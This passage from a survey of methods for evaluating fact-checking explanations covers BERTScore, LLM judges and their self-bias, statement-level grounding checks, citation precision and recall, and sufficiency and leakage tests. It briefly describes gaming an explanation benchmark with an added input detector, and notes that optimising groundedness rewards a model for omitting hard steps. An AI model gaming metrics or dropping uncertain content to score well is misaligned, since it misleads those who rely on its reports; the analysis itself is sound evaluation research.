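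The number of alternatives can grow quickly with the number of hops. If a claim needs three hops and each has two passages that could support it, there are eight valid chains. A scorer with several references $r_1, \dots, r_k$ can use the best match, $\max_i F(c, r_i)$, but *EX-FEVER* has only one explanation per claim. It acknowledges that the same fact may appear in several Wikipedia articles and that it ignored this to keep annotation manageable.

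### Comparing embeddings

BERTScore tries to give credit for paraphrases. It uses contextual embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes for each token based on the surrounding text. Each token in the candidate $c$ gets its highest cosine similarity to any token in the reference $r$, and precision is the average:

$$P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} \max_{j \in r} \cos(\mathbf{c}_i, \mathbf{r}_j)$$

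Recall does the same starting from the reference, and the final score combines the two as above. "Came out" can now get credit for matching "released". But the candidate with the swapped months should still score close to 1, because each of its words also appears in the reference, mostly with the same neighbours.

BERTScores also tend to bunch together. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a study of story generation, 32 system configurations scored between 8.02 and 9.08 on a ten-point scale, while LLM judges gave them between 3.30 and 9.39. The rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.70, but a BERTScore of 8 out of 10 could belong to one of the worst systems. Scores also depend on the embedding model, the layer and any rescaling, so numbers from papers with different settings aren't comparable. *FindLink* (2026) lists all three settings for this reason.

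Evidence on whether these metrics match human ratings is discouraging. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) tested ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two other metrics on a related task, writing factual replies to hate speech, and found no statistically significant correlation with 26 annotators' ratings of relevance, factuality, cogency and correctness.

### What an LLM judge does

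An LLM judge receives a rubric that defines the criteria, along with the material to grade. For a fact-checking explanation, this usually means the claim, the evidence and the explanation, with or without a gold text. The judge returns a score for each criterion, often from 1 to 5. G-Eval, a widely used method, first has the judge reason about the criterion and then weights each possible score $k$ by its probability:

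$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

A judge that gives 4 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4 thus produces a score of 4.4.

Researchers often choose the judge with little care. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) rejects ROUGE as too superficial but uses the outdated GPT-3.5 to rate misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability. In *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025), the models that wrote the explanations also graded them, which risks *egocentric bias*, a judge's tendency to give its own output higher scores.

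Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, publish their whole rubric. FaithLens is an 8-billion-parameter model that decides whether a document supports a claim and explains its answer, and its test data include *HoVer*. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

- **Readability:** the explanation is clear, unambiguous and in a logical order.
- **Helpfulness:** it guides the user to understand why the model reached its conclusion.
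- **Informativeness:** it gives detailed and specific content, even beyond what the conclusion strictly needs.

None of these directly measures whether the statements in the explanation are true to the document. The third rewards extra material, so it works against minimality. The second sounds like a test of faithfulness, which a judge can't assess from the text alone. Si and colleagues also graded only explanations that came with correct verdicts, so the scores don't show how persuasive a system's explanations are when its verdict is wrong.

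They repeated the grading with GPT-5-mini to look for bias. The table gives each judge's scores as percentages, with GPT-4.1's first.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Readability | Helpfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8 / 94.4 | 98.2 / 95.3 | 86.1 / 86.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 / 95.3 | 95.2 / 94.6 | 83.2 / 82.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.7 / 90.7 | 94.6 / 93.8 | 83.7 / 83.5 |
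| FaithLens | 92.4 / 91.9 | 93.4 / 93.7 | 85.4 / 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 / 90.2 | 84.8 / 84.6 | 73.0 / 72.5 |

GPT-4.1's readability score fell by 4.5 points when GPT-5-mini was the judge instead of GPT-4.1, while Claude's fell by 5.0 and GPT-5.2's by 4.4. Si and colleagues conclude from GPT-4.1's drop that it favours its own writing, but GPT-5-mini seems to grade readability more harshly for most models, so the drop is poor evidence of this egocentric bias. GPT-4.1's readability score of 99.8 also leaves almost no room to distinguish a good explanation from a better one.

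Three students then compared explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o on 120 samples. By majority vote, FaithLens won 47% of the comparisons on informativeness and lost 12%. On helpfulness it won 43% and lost 13%, but on readability it won only 15% and lost 23%. GPT-4.1 had ranked the two models as the students did on all three criteria, while GPT-5-mini put FaithLens ahead on readability too. GPT-4.1's agreement with the students is encouraging, but ranking two systems correctly is much easier than grading individual explanations.

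### Do the scores match people's ratings?

Several statistics measure agreement on individual explanations. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's $\rho$ does the same for ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ looks at pairs of explanations. If the judge and the people order $C$ pairs the same way and $D$ pairs the opposite way, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

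Cohen's $\kappa$ compares the observed rate of exact agreement $p_o$ with the rate expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

An LLM judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores without agreeing with them. For example, a judge that always gives one point more than people do has a perfect correlation with them but never gives the same score.

In *FinGrAct*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2025) made the most direct comparison for fact-checking. They collected 203 false or partly true claims with explanations, and three annotators rated how *actionable* each explanation was, meaning how well it corrected the claim's errors and backed the corrections with sources. They tested G-Eval, Prometheus (an open model trained to grade against a detailed rubric) and their own method, also called FinGrAct. Their method splits the claim into parts, lists the errors and their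 corrections, and checks whether the explanation contains each one. It also checks for supporting links.

| Judge, without web access | Pearson's $r$ | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs ordered as people did, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.147 | 0.117 | 56% |
| Prometheus | 0.328 | 0.294 | 65% |
| FinGrAct | 0.460 | 0.409 | 70% |

The last column is calculated from $\tau$, and guessing would give 50%. G-Eval is barely better than guessing. It used the same version of GPT-4 as FinGrAct, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from FinGrAct's use of many narrow questions instead of one broad one. However, FinGrAct had an advantage because the team that designed it also wrote the annotators' guidelines. Even its correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in human ratings ($0.46^2 \approx 0.21$).

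Actionability is also the wrong measure for supported claims. *CAAFC* (2026) used FinGrAct to grade its own system's explanations, and most scored 6 or 7 out of 7. Most of the explanations that scored below 4 were for true claims, which contain no errors to correct. The gold explanation for the Mayer claim would presumably score low too.

Another option is to train a judge on human ratings. Feher and colleagues paid 41 crowd workers to rate 2,621 explanations, with three workers rating each, and trained a classifier to predict the ratings. On questions about contradiction and invented facts, its predictions correlated with the ratings at around 0.7. It was only slightly better than a trivial baseline at predicting whether an explanation was rated convincing. But the workers often disagreed, and all three gave the same rating to only 12% to 24% of explanations, depending on the question. After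 discarding unreliable workers, Feher and colleagues used ChatGPT to break ties on contradiction and invented facts, so the 0.7 partly measures agreement with another language model.

Results from other fields suggest that how well LLM judges agree with humans depends heavily on the criterion. *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public health answers, found that an LLM judge agreed with human reviewers on what the study calls faithfulness about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, with $\kappa$ around 0.6 to 0.7. On factual consistency, $\kappa$ was near zero. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked LLM judges whether highlighted passages were sufficient to explain a court's decision, which is close to what a multi-hop explanation needs. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly only fair, with $\kappa$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample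 of 30 documents was too small for a precise estimate.

Agreement between LLM judges is not enough to validate their ratings either. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two judges' ratings of how trustworthy explanations were had a correlation of 0.86, while a third judge's ratings were unrelated to either. None of the three judges' ratings correlated significantly with those from a user study, although the sample was small.

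### Judges that rationalise their ratings

Judges usually give reasons for their scores, but sensible reasons may not be evidence that a score is sound. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by having five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters choose the better of two summaries and explain their choice. In most experiments the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was really better. The researchers then changed the labels that told the judge whether a language model or older software had written each summary.

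Judges asked for a direct verdict almost never called a tie, even with no labels shown. After judging under swapped labels, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time when shown the true ones. No condition repeated the question with the labels unchanged, so some of these changes may have come from asking twice.

Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdicts stayed the same. These figures are hard to believe because under their formula, $(1 - \cos)/2$, a change of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be extraordinary for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also define. Either way, the result suggests that much of the wording doesn't depend on what decided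 the verdict.

Padding one summary with redundant text also shifted 4% to 11% of verdicts towards it. Telling judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shift to between 9% and 14%. It fell to at most 2% when judges wrote notes with quotations for each criterion and then scored from the locked notes alone. With this method, judges revised only 5% to 22% of verdicts after seeing the true labels. Tapwal and colleagues tested small models and give no confidence intervals, so the effects may be quite different for stronger judges or for fact-checking explanations.

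Si and colleagues include a similar cue in their prompt. They tell the judge that the model whose explanation it will grade has already reached the correct verdict. Grading the same explanations with and without this cue would show how much it raises the scores.

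## Checking each statement against the evidence

To find out whether an explanation is grounded, researchers usually break it into statements and compare each one with the evidence, because a single grade for the whole explanation doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

### Splitting, rewriting and comparing

A system might explain the John Mayer claim this way: "John Mayer's first EP was *Inside Wants Out*, which Columbia Records later re-released. It belongs to Sony Music Entertainment." The first sentence makes two statements, and one could be right while the other is wrong. FActScore, an influential method from 2023, splits sentences into single facts because one yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit a sentence that contains several, as *Wyvern* (2026) explains.

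The last statement can't be checked on its own, because "it" could mean the EP or the label. A second step, decontextualisation, rewrites the statement as "Columbia Records belongs to Sony Music Entertainment." *How Grounded is Wikipedia* (2025) calls the two steps complementary, because splitting divides a sentence and decontextualisation adds information to the parts.

The third step pairs each statement $s_i$ with passages $C_i$, which may be the ones the explanation cites, the ones a search finds, or all the evidence. An entailment model or a large language model then returns $\phi(C_i, s_i) = 1$ if the passages support the statement and 0 if they don't. The results for $n$ statements can be combined strictly or as an average:

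$$G_{\text{strict}} = \min_i \phi(C_i, s_i), \qquad G_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(C_i, s_i)$$

The first two steps can introduce errors. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting can strip away context. Rewriting can add missing information and so repair a faulty explanation. If the original explanation said only that "the label" belongs to Sony, the rewriting model might insert "Columbia Records" from the evidence. The statement would then pass, even though the explanation never named the bridge entity.

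Splitting or rewriting statements doesn't change the scores of newer checkers much. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split or rewrite the statements in 12 test sets, and the average scores of ten checkers changed by half a point or less. Splitting is still useful for showing a reader which part of a sentence failed the check.

### Kotonya and Toni's coherence properties

Kotonya and Toni proposed three formal properties in their work on public health claims. Let $C$ be the claim and $e_1, \dots, e_N$ the sentences of the explanation, and write $\models$ for "entails":

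- **Strong global coherence:** every sentence entails the claim ($e_i \models C$ for all $i$).
- **Weak global coherence:** no sentence contradicts the claim ($e_i \not\models \neg C$ for all $i$).
- **Local coherence:** no two sentences contradict each other ($e_i \not\models \neg e_j$ for all $i, j$).

These properties compare sentences with the claim and with each other, but never with the evidence. An invented explanation can therefore satisfy all three.

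Strong global coherence is also the wrong standard for a multi-hop claim, because it requires every sentence to entail the claim. Each of the three gold sentences about Mayer covers only one hop, so none of them does. A sentence could entail the claim only by stating the whole chain of reasoning or restating the claim. For false claims, Kotonya and Toni count a contradicting sentence as neutral, so a good refutation can meet the standard for weak global coherence but not strong.

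Kotonya and Toni had five people rate 25 gold explanations, and 76.8% of the ratings indicated strong global coherence. Three entailment models classified only 1.3% to 8.7% of the gold explanations in the full test set as having this property. Much of the gap may be because the raters answered questions about agreement and relevance, which are looser than entailment. Kotonya and Toni considered the models reliable for the other two properties. But for one of these, weak global coherence, human ratings were 88.8% for one of the paper's two explanation systems and 76.8% for the other, while each entailment model's scores for the two systems differed by less than a percentage point.

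*Tell Me Why* later applied the same properties to large language models. When GPT-4 was prompted without examples, 1.4% of its explanations had strong global coherence, 92.7% had weak global coherence and 81.0% had local coherence. When Llama-70B was prompted with examples, 30.4% of its explanations had strong global coherence. Human annotators, however, preferred GPT-4's explanations. They found that 76.9% of them added nothing from outside the evidence, left out nothing important and pointed to the right verdict, compared with 32.7% of Llama's. A metric that favours restating the claim can easily reward a model for explaining less, as in one of Llama's explanations, which was a single sentence denying the claim.

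Local coherence is also incomplete, because it compares statements only in pairs. Suppose an explanation states that Columbia re-released the EP, that Sony owns Columbia, and that no Sony-owned label re-released the EP. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) therefore requires that no subset of the statements be contradictory.

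### Statements that join two passages

A writer might combine the last two hops of the Mayer explanation into one sentence: "The label that re-released his debut EP belongs to Sony." The article on the EP doesn't mention who owns Columbia, and the article on Columbia doesn't mention the EP, so a checker that compares the sentence with one passage at a time will reject it twice, even though it is correct.

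Pooling the passages fixes this. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that later work on citations has often used. *Citation recall* gives a sentence 1 if all its cited passages together entail it, and 0 otherwise. But a system could score well on recall by citing everything, and the score wouldn't show which passages the sentence needed. For this reason, *Attributable by Construction* (2026) includes a trivial system that over-cites as a comparison.

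*Citation precision* looks for unnecessary passages by removing one at a time. A passage $c$ among the cited passages $C$ counts as irrelevant to sentence $s$ if it can't support the sentence alone and the others can do so without it:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

The table applies this test to the compressed sentence. The last two rows assume invented articles.

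| Passages cited | Passages judged irrelevant | Is this right? |
|---|---|---|
| EP article, Columbia article | None | Yes |
| The same two, plus an article on a different Mayer album | The album article | Yes |
| EP article, Columbia article, and a second article reporting the re-release | The EP article and the second article | No, because the sentence needs one of them |
| Columbia article, and an article containing the whole chain | The Columbia article | Debatable, because it supports part of the sentence |

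*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) describes the problem in the third row, where two passages each look unnecessary because they contain the same information. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives a real case like the one in the fourth row and argues that the citation was reasonable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test overlooks partial support. They also chose not to require a minimal set of citations, because people often cite extra sources to make an important statement more credible.

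Another option is to separate sourced facts from inferences. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) labels each step of an argument by whether it should follow from a source, from earlier steps, or from both. Kwon and colleagues' system writes explanations in separate sourced and logical steps. A sourced step may use only one passage, and a logical step may use only earlier steps. For the Mayer claim, the two sourced steps would be that Columbia Records re-released the EP and that Sony owns Columbia, and a logical step would conclude that a Sony-owned label re-released the EP. A checker could then test every sourced step against one passage without rejecting the conclusion. The text is more repetitive, but it has to name Columbia Records, which connects the two sourced facts.

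This separation doesn't help with statements about missing evidence. No passage entails a statement like "The evidence doesn't establish who owns the label", so an ordinary entailment check would mark it as ungrounded even when it is correct. To verify it, the checker would have to search all the evidence and confirm that the fact isn't there.

### Hiding a citation and asking where it belongs

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested citations differently. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 explain 100 claims from PolitiHop, the dataset built from PolitiFact articles. Each model received the claim, the correct verdict and numbered evidence passages, and was told to cite the passages in its explanation. PolitiHop's annotators selected the passages in one condition, and the model writing the explanation selected them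 in the other.

The researchers then picked one passage at random for each claim and removed its citation marks from the explanation. Annotators read the passage and the full explanation and selected every sentence that should cite it. If $R$ is the set of sentences that originally cited the passage and $A$ is the annotator's selection, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

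F1 combines precision and recall with the same formula as in ROUGE. One example claim is that Facebook donates a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy. According to the hidden passage, Facebook doesn't make donations based on shares. An annotator who selects two sentences, including the one that cited this passage, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

Because annotators see the whole explanation, they can interpret a pronoun or a compressed sentence without rewriting it. They can also match a sentence to two passages if it combines both. But the test measures only whether sentences and passages match, which is a weaker condition than groundedness. If an explanation stated that Universal owns Columbia Records and cited the article on Columbia, an annotator would probably restore the citation correctly, even though the article names Sony as the owner.

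Xing and colleagues recruited 68 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had five work on each claim. They also automated the task with six language models, which could check every cited passage instead of just one per claim. The table shows F1 with people and with GPT-4 as annotators. The last column shows the share of explanations in which GPT-4 scored at least 0.6 for every passage.

| Explanation by | Evidence chosen by | People, one passage | GPT-4, one passage | GPT-4, all passages | All passages pass |
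|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | People | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Llama 2 | People | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4% |

According to the paper's abstract, human-curated evidence is essential for better explanations, but the human ratings don't support this. GPT-4's best result, 0.74, came with evidence it had selected itself, and the other two models did about equally well with either kind of evidence. The conclusion is based on the automatic results, especially the last two columns.

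Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, since people checked one passage per claim and the automatic annotators could check them all. Coverage can't fully explain the difference for GPT-4's texts, because GPT-4 rated the human-selected evidence higher, by 0.69 to 0.62, even when it also checked one passage per claim. The other five automatic annotators did the same. The disagreement is therefore mainly between people and language models. The reason for it is unclear, but the human annotators agreed with each other less when people had selected the evidence, so those ratings may be noisier.

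The drop from 31% to 9% also overstates the effect of the evidence. GPT-4 chose an average of 5.07 passages per claim, compared with 3.16 for people, and an explanation with more passages has more chances to fail. If each passage passes independently at the same rate, a success rate of 31% with 3.16 passages implies a rate of about 69% per passage. At that rate, only about 15% of explanations with 5.07 passages would pass, so the number of passages alone could account for more than two thirds of the drop.

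In the experiment, GPT-4's checks matched the human annotators' much more closely than those of two entailment models did. GPT-4 scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the entailment models scored 0.34 and 0.29. The entailment models were given each sentence without the rest of the explanation, so they had trouble with sentences that depended on context. GPT-4's score is somewhat high because Xing and colleagues pooled all the annotators' selections and treated all wrong selections as the same.

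### How accurate current checkers are

Checkers have improved since GPT-4, the 2023 model that agreed best with the human annotators in that experiment. Si and colleagues report a macro-F1 on the multi-hop claims in *HoVer* of 73.6 for GPT-4o and 82.9 for both GPT-5.2 and their own FaithLens.

The most common benchmark for such checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of statements paired with documents. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report an average balanced accuracy of 79.51% for their company's system in November 2026, against 79.45% for the best system on the public leaderboard. Balanced accuracy averages how often a checker accepts supported statements and how often it rejects unsupported ones. GauntletScore splits each statement into parts, asks up to three models questions about them, and counts a contradiction only when two models agree. It beat two of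 its models used alone by about two points. On a sample of 2,992 statements, though, its lead over the third and strongest model was not statistically significant, so the splitting and voting may add little accuracy.

These scores are a poor guide to multi-hop explanations. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) analysed the reasoning GPT-4o-mini wrote for 24,100 LLM-AggreFact examples and found that it mostly consisted of locating matching text. Step-by-step checking appeared in at most about 0.9% of examples in any dataset. They had discarded the 21% of examples that GPT-4o-mini labelled incorrectly, which were probably harder on average, so the benchmark may demand more reasoning than this suggests. In AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, about half the examples required combining information. The six systems with the best overall averages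 scored only 63.9% to 67.8% on that dataset, while GauntletScore reached 76.45%.

### One wrong statement among several correct ones

Under the strict rule, a checker's error on a single statement can change the verdict on the whole explanation. The two weaker models in GauntletScore each accepted about 89% of supported statements and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If errors are independent, a checker with these rates would pass about 70% of fully grounded three-statement explanations ($0.89^3$). It would also pass about 26% of three-statement explanations with one ungrounded statement ($0.33 \times 0.89^2$).

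Averaging gives partial credit but can obscure an error that breaks the reasoning. If an explanation gets the first two hops of the Mayer claim right but wrongly names Universal as Columbia's owner, its average is 0.67 and its strict score is 0. The strict score is more appropriate because the verdict depends on every hop.

People who grade a whole text may not apply the strict rule, even when the instructions imply it. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this on four benchmarks in which each summary has a single label. Five open language models judged every sentence, and the minimum and mean of those judgments were compared with the benchmark labels. The mean correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

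Model errors could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum completely but the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues calculated how inaccurate a model could be before this became a problem, then checked 492 sentences by hand and found that all five models were accurate enough.

The strongest statistical evidence comes from HaluEval, with 20,000 summaries. For Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models, the correlation with HaluEval's labels was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. But most of these labels depend on how the summaries were produced. The original summary of each article was labelled correct, and one that ChatGPT was told to get wrong was labelled incorrect, so the result is weak evidence about how people rate texts. On the other three benchmarks, the differences between the mean and the minimum were usually small compared with their margins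 of error.

The manual review is more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues took summaries labelled faithful in which each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence as unsupported, and reviewed up to 25 from each benchmark. Of the 78 sentences that all five models had flagged, 61 were unsupported. Summaries in which every model had flagged a sentence made up between 2% and 40% of those labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark.

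No comparable study exists for multi-hop explanations, but the same habit would do more harm there. A reader who finds two correct hops and overlooks the third may call the whole explanation grounded. An automatic metric that averages over statements would then agree with people better than one that requires every statement to be supported. Researchers who choose metrics by human agreement would therefore pick the averaging metric, even though it misses broken reasoning chains. Asking people to judge each statement separately avoids this, though it takes longer.

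### Grounded but incomplete or unfaithful

Even a perfect checker would test only the statements an explanation contains. If the Mayer explanation wrongly names Universal as the owner, deleting that sentence raises the explanation's average from 0.67 to 1 and its strict score from 0 to 1. The remaining text is fully grounded but insufficient. Training a model only to maximise groundedness would therefore reward it for leaving out hops it is likely to get wrong.

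The score also doesn't depend on how the model reached its verdict, so a model that chose its verdict because the claim contains no negation still gets a perfect score if it outputs the gold explanation.

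## Testing whether an explanation contains everything the verdict needs

Researchers look for facts missing from an explanation by giving the text to a model to see whether it reaches the verdict, or by deleting part of the text to see whether the verdict changes. These tests show different things depending on how researchers define a "sufficient" explanation.

### Two meanings of sufficiency

So far, an explanation has counted as sufficient if its facts settle the claim, regardless of how any model uses the text. In research on highlights, a selection of text is sufficient if the model gives the same verdict when its input is reduced to that selection. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this second meaning into a score and paired it with another score, called comprehensiveness.

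Let $x$ be the full input, $r$ the highlighted part, and $x \setminus r$ the input with the highlight cut out. Let $m(\cdot)_j$ be the probability the model gives to verdict $j$, the one it chose for the full input. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Despite its name, a sufficiency score is better when it is low, because that means the model is about as confident with the highlight alone as with the full text. For comprehensiveness, a high score is better, since it shows that the model loses confidence when the highlight is removed.

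Suppose a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.92 for the John Mayer claim, 0.88 given only the claim and the key evidence sentences, and 0.35 without those sentences. The sufficiency score is 0.04 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.57, both good. Now take a model that answers "supported" whenever a claim contains no negation. Its probability stays at 0.92 with any evidence, so a passage about an unrelated album gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 even though it doesn't help verify the claim. The comprehensiveness score is also 0, which shows that the passage had no effect on the verdict.

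DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking words by importance on FEVER claims, using a model built on BERT. LIME, which estimates importance by repeatedly changing the input and observing the output, scored 0.212 on comprehensiveness and 0.014 on sufficiency. The model's attention weights scored 0.037 and 0.122, nearly the same as randomly chosen words (0.034 and 0.122), so they were almost useless as highlights by these measures.

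Developers can also game the scores. Text with pieces cut out looks different from ordinary text, so they can add a small detector that recognises it and changes the model's output only then. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), this trick raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset about clinical trials, while the model's F1 on ordinary inputs stayed at 58.2.

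### Training a model to select enough evidence

In *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*, Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022) trained a system to select evidence that preserves the verdict. (A different Si led the work on FaithLens.) They used FEVEROUS, a dataset whose claims draw on both sentences and table cells from Wikipedia. Each claim came with 20 pieces of evidence, of which an average of about four were gold.

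The system, SaGP, treats the pieces of evidence as nodes in a graph. It learns which links to ignore and then selects a smaller graph. Three penalties guide the training:

- **Fidelity** penalises a verdict from the smaller graph that differs from the verdict from the full graph.
- **Compactness** penalises a blurred division between selected and rejected pieces.
- **Topology** penalises the system if it can't rebuild the original links from what it has learned.

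SaGP labelled 85.2% of claims correctly, close to the 85.6% the original model reached with all the evidence. But it got both the verdict and the complete set of gold evidence right for only 41.2% of claims. Training on human evidence labels raised this to 53.2% but lowered verdict accuracy to 82.2%. The score seems to require an exact match, so some of the failures are probably selections with one extra piece. SaGP also reduces the weight of rejected pieces without always removing them, so they may still affect the verdict. Even so, preserving a model's verdict is much easier than finding the evidence that justifies it.

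Si, Zhu and Zhou removed all "not enough information" claims because these have no gold evidence. The data used for SaGP therefore included no cases where the correct response was that no selection of evidence would be enough.

A year later, Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023), in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, selected words and sentences together. Their system, CURE, leaves a trained verifier unchanged and learns which parts of its input to hide. The fidelity penalty is the distance between the verifier's raw scores $f$ for the full input $G$ and for the reduced input $G_R$:

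$$\mathcal{L}_F = \lVert f(G) - f(G_R) \rVert_2$$

A consistency penalty applies when CURE keeps words in sentences it has rejected. A third penalty, for salience, leads it to favour sentences that people marked as evidence and words that a standard method rates as important.

On HoVer, CURE's fidelity distance was 0.229, and the next-best method's was 0.706. Hiding everything CURE didn't keep lowered the verifier's accuracy from 80.0% to 77.0%. CURE tended to keep page titles, which makes sense because titles often name the bridge entities in multi-hop claims. The results on PolitiHop were less impressive, since CURE's accuracy of 69.5% only matched three baselines whose scores are exactly what a system would get by always choosing the most common label.

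The *HoVer* results also show that a model can have the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. CURE's chosen sentences matched the gold ones with an F1 of 0.938. A simpler pipeline, which selected sentences and passed them to a separate classifier, matched them slightly better, at 0.943, but labelled only 62.6% of the claims correctly. Another method scored 0.942 on sentences and 51.1% on verdicts, about the same as guessing. Both methods' selections were about as complete as CURE's, so the classifiers must have failed to use them.

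### Recovering the verdict from an explanation

A highlight is part of the input, so a researcher can feed it back into the verifier. Free text needs a different test, *verdict recovery*, in which a second model predicts the verdict from the explanation. If the prediction is right, the explanation presumably contained what the second model needed.

In the verdict stage of the *EX-FEVER* baseline, a BERT classifier receives the claim and an explanation, but not the articles, and assigns one of three labels. The table shows its accuracy with different explanations.

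| Explanations used to train BERT | Tested on generated explanations (%) | Tested on gold explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the BERT-based retriever's articles | 67.7 | 76.7 |
| Generated from MDR's articles | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| Gold | – | 99.3 |

*EX-FEVER* interprets the 99.3% as a sign that the gold explanations are high quality. That may be partly true. A gold explanation for a supported claim names every bridge entity and gives one fact per article, so it should be fairly easy to compare with the claim.

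Label leakage could produce the same score. BERT could predict the label without checking any facts by learning the stock phrases for each label, such as "not 21 December 1975" for refuted claims or the fixed opening "There is no information" for claims that can't be judged. This is an inference from the annotation rules and the other scores, which are indirect evidence.

The same gold explanations produced only 76.9% when BERT had trained on generated ones. The facts were identical, so the 22-point difference must come from what BERT learned in training. It may have learned the phrasing that goes with each label. Training on gold explanations may also have taught it to rely on the facts in them, which would have worked poorly with generated explanations because they often lacked a needed article.

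A score of 99.3% is also suspiciously high, given that the annotators of *HoVer* could not reliably tell "refuted" claims from those with "not enough information". The labels in *EX-FEVER* may be cleaner, because annotators wrote each claim to fit its label. But they also wrote the explanation to fit the label, so if a label is wrong, the explanation will usually support it, and BERT will be scored as correct for predicting it.

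GEAR, an older graph-based verifier, reached only 61.1% after training on the gold explanations. This seems to count against leakage, since GEAR had access to the same phrasing, but it could also mean that GEAR learned the easiest cue and little else. If annotators followed the rules, the fixed "no information" opening appears in about 26% of the dataset. A model that recognised only this opening, and guessed between "supported" and "refuted" for everything else, would be right about 59% of the time, though the similarity to GEAR's score may be a coincidence.

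A simple control would be to train the same BERT classifier on gold explanations with the claims hidden. Even a sufficient explanation shouldn't allow anyone to judge a claim they haven't seen, so accuracy well above one third would mean that the wording reveals the label. *EX-FEVER* reports no such control. The fixed opening almost certainly leaks some information about the label, but how much of the 99.3% depends on this is unknown.

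### Adjusting the score for leakage

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that includes this kind of control. It scores an explanation on whether it helps an observer predict a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The observer makes one prediction from the input alone, one from the input and the explanation, and one from the explanation alone. If the observer correctly predicts the model's output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking.

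The measure calculates the benefit separately for leaking explanations ($k=1$) and the rest ($k=0$). Let $a_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly with both the input and explanation $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone. With $n_k$ explanations in group $k$,

$$g_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} (a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

Here are two invented systems with 100 explanations each:

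| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 80 | 20 |
| Correct predictions for these, without and with the explanation | 48, 80 | 12, 20 |
| Gain, $g_1$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Other explanations | 20 | 80 |
| Correct predictions for these, without and with the explanation | 12, 10 | 48, 70 |
| Gain, $g_0$ | −0.10 | 0.275 |
| Overall gain, ignoring leakage | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LAS | 0.15 | 0.34 |

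Both systems raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 90%. System A's explanations help only when they reveal the output, and the others make the observer slightly less accurate. System B's explanations help whether or not they reveal the output, so its score is more than twice System A's.

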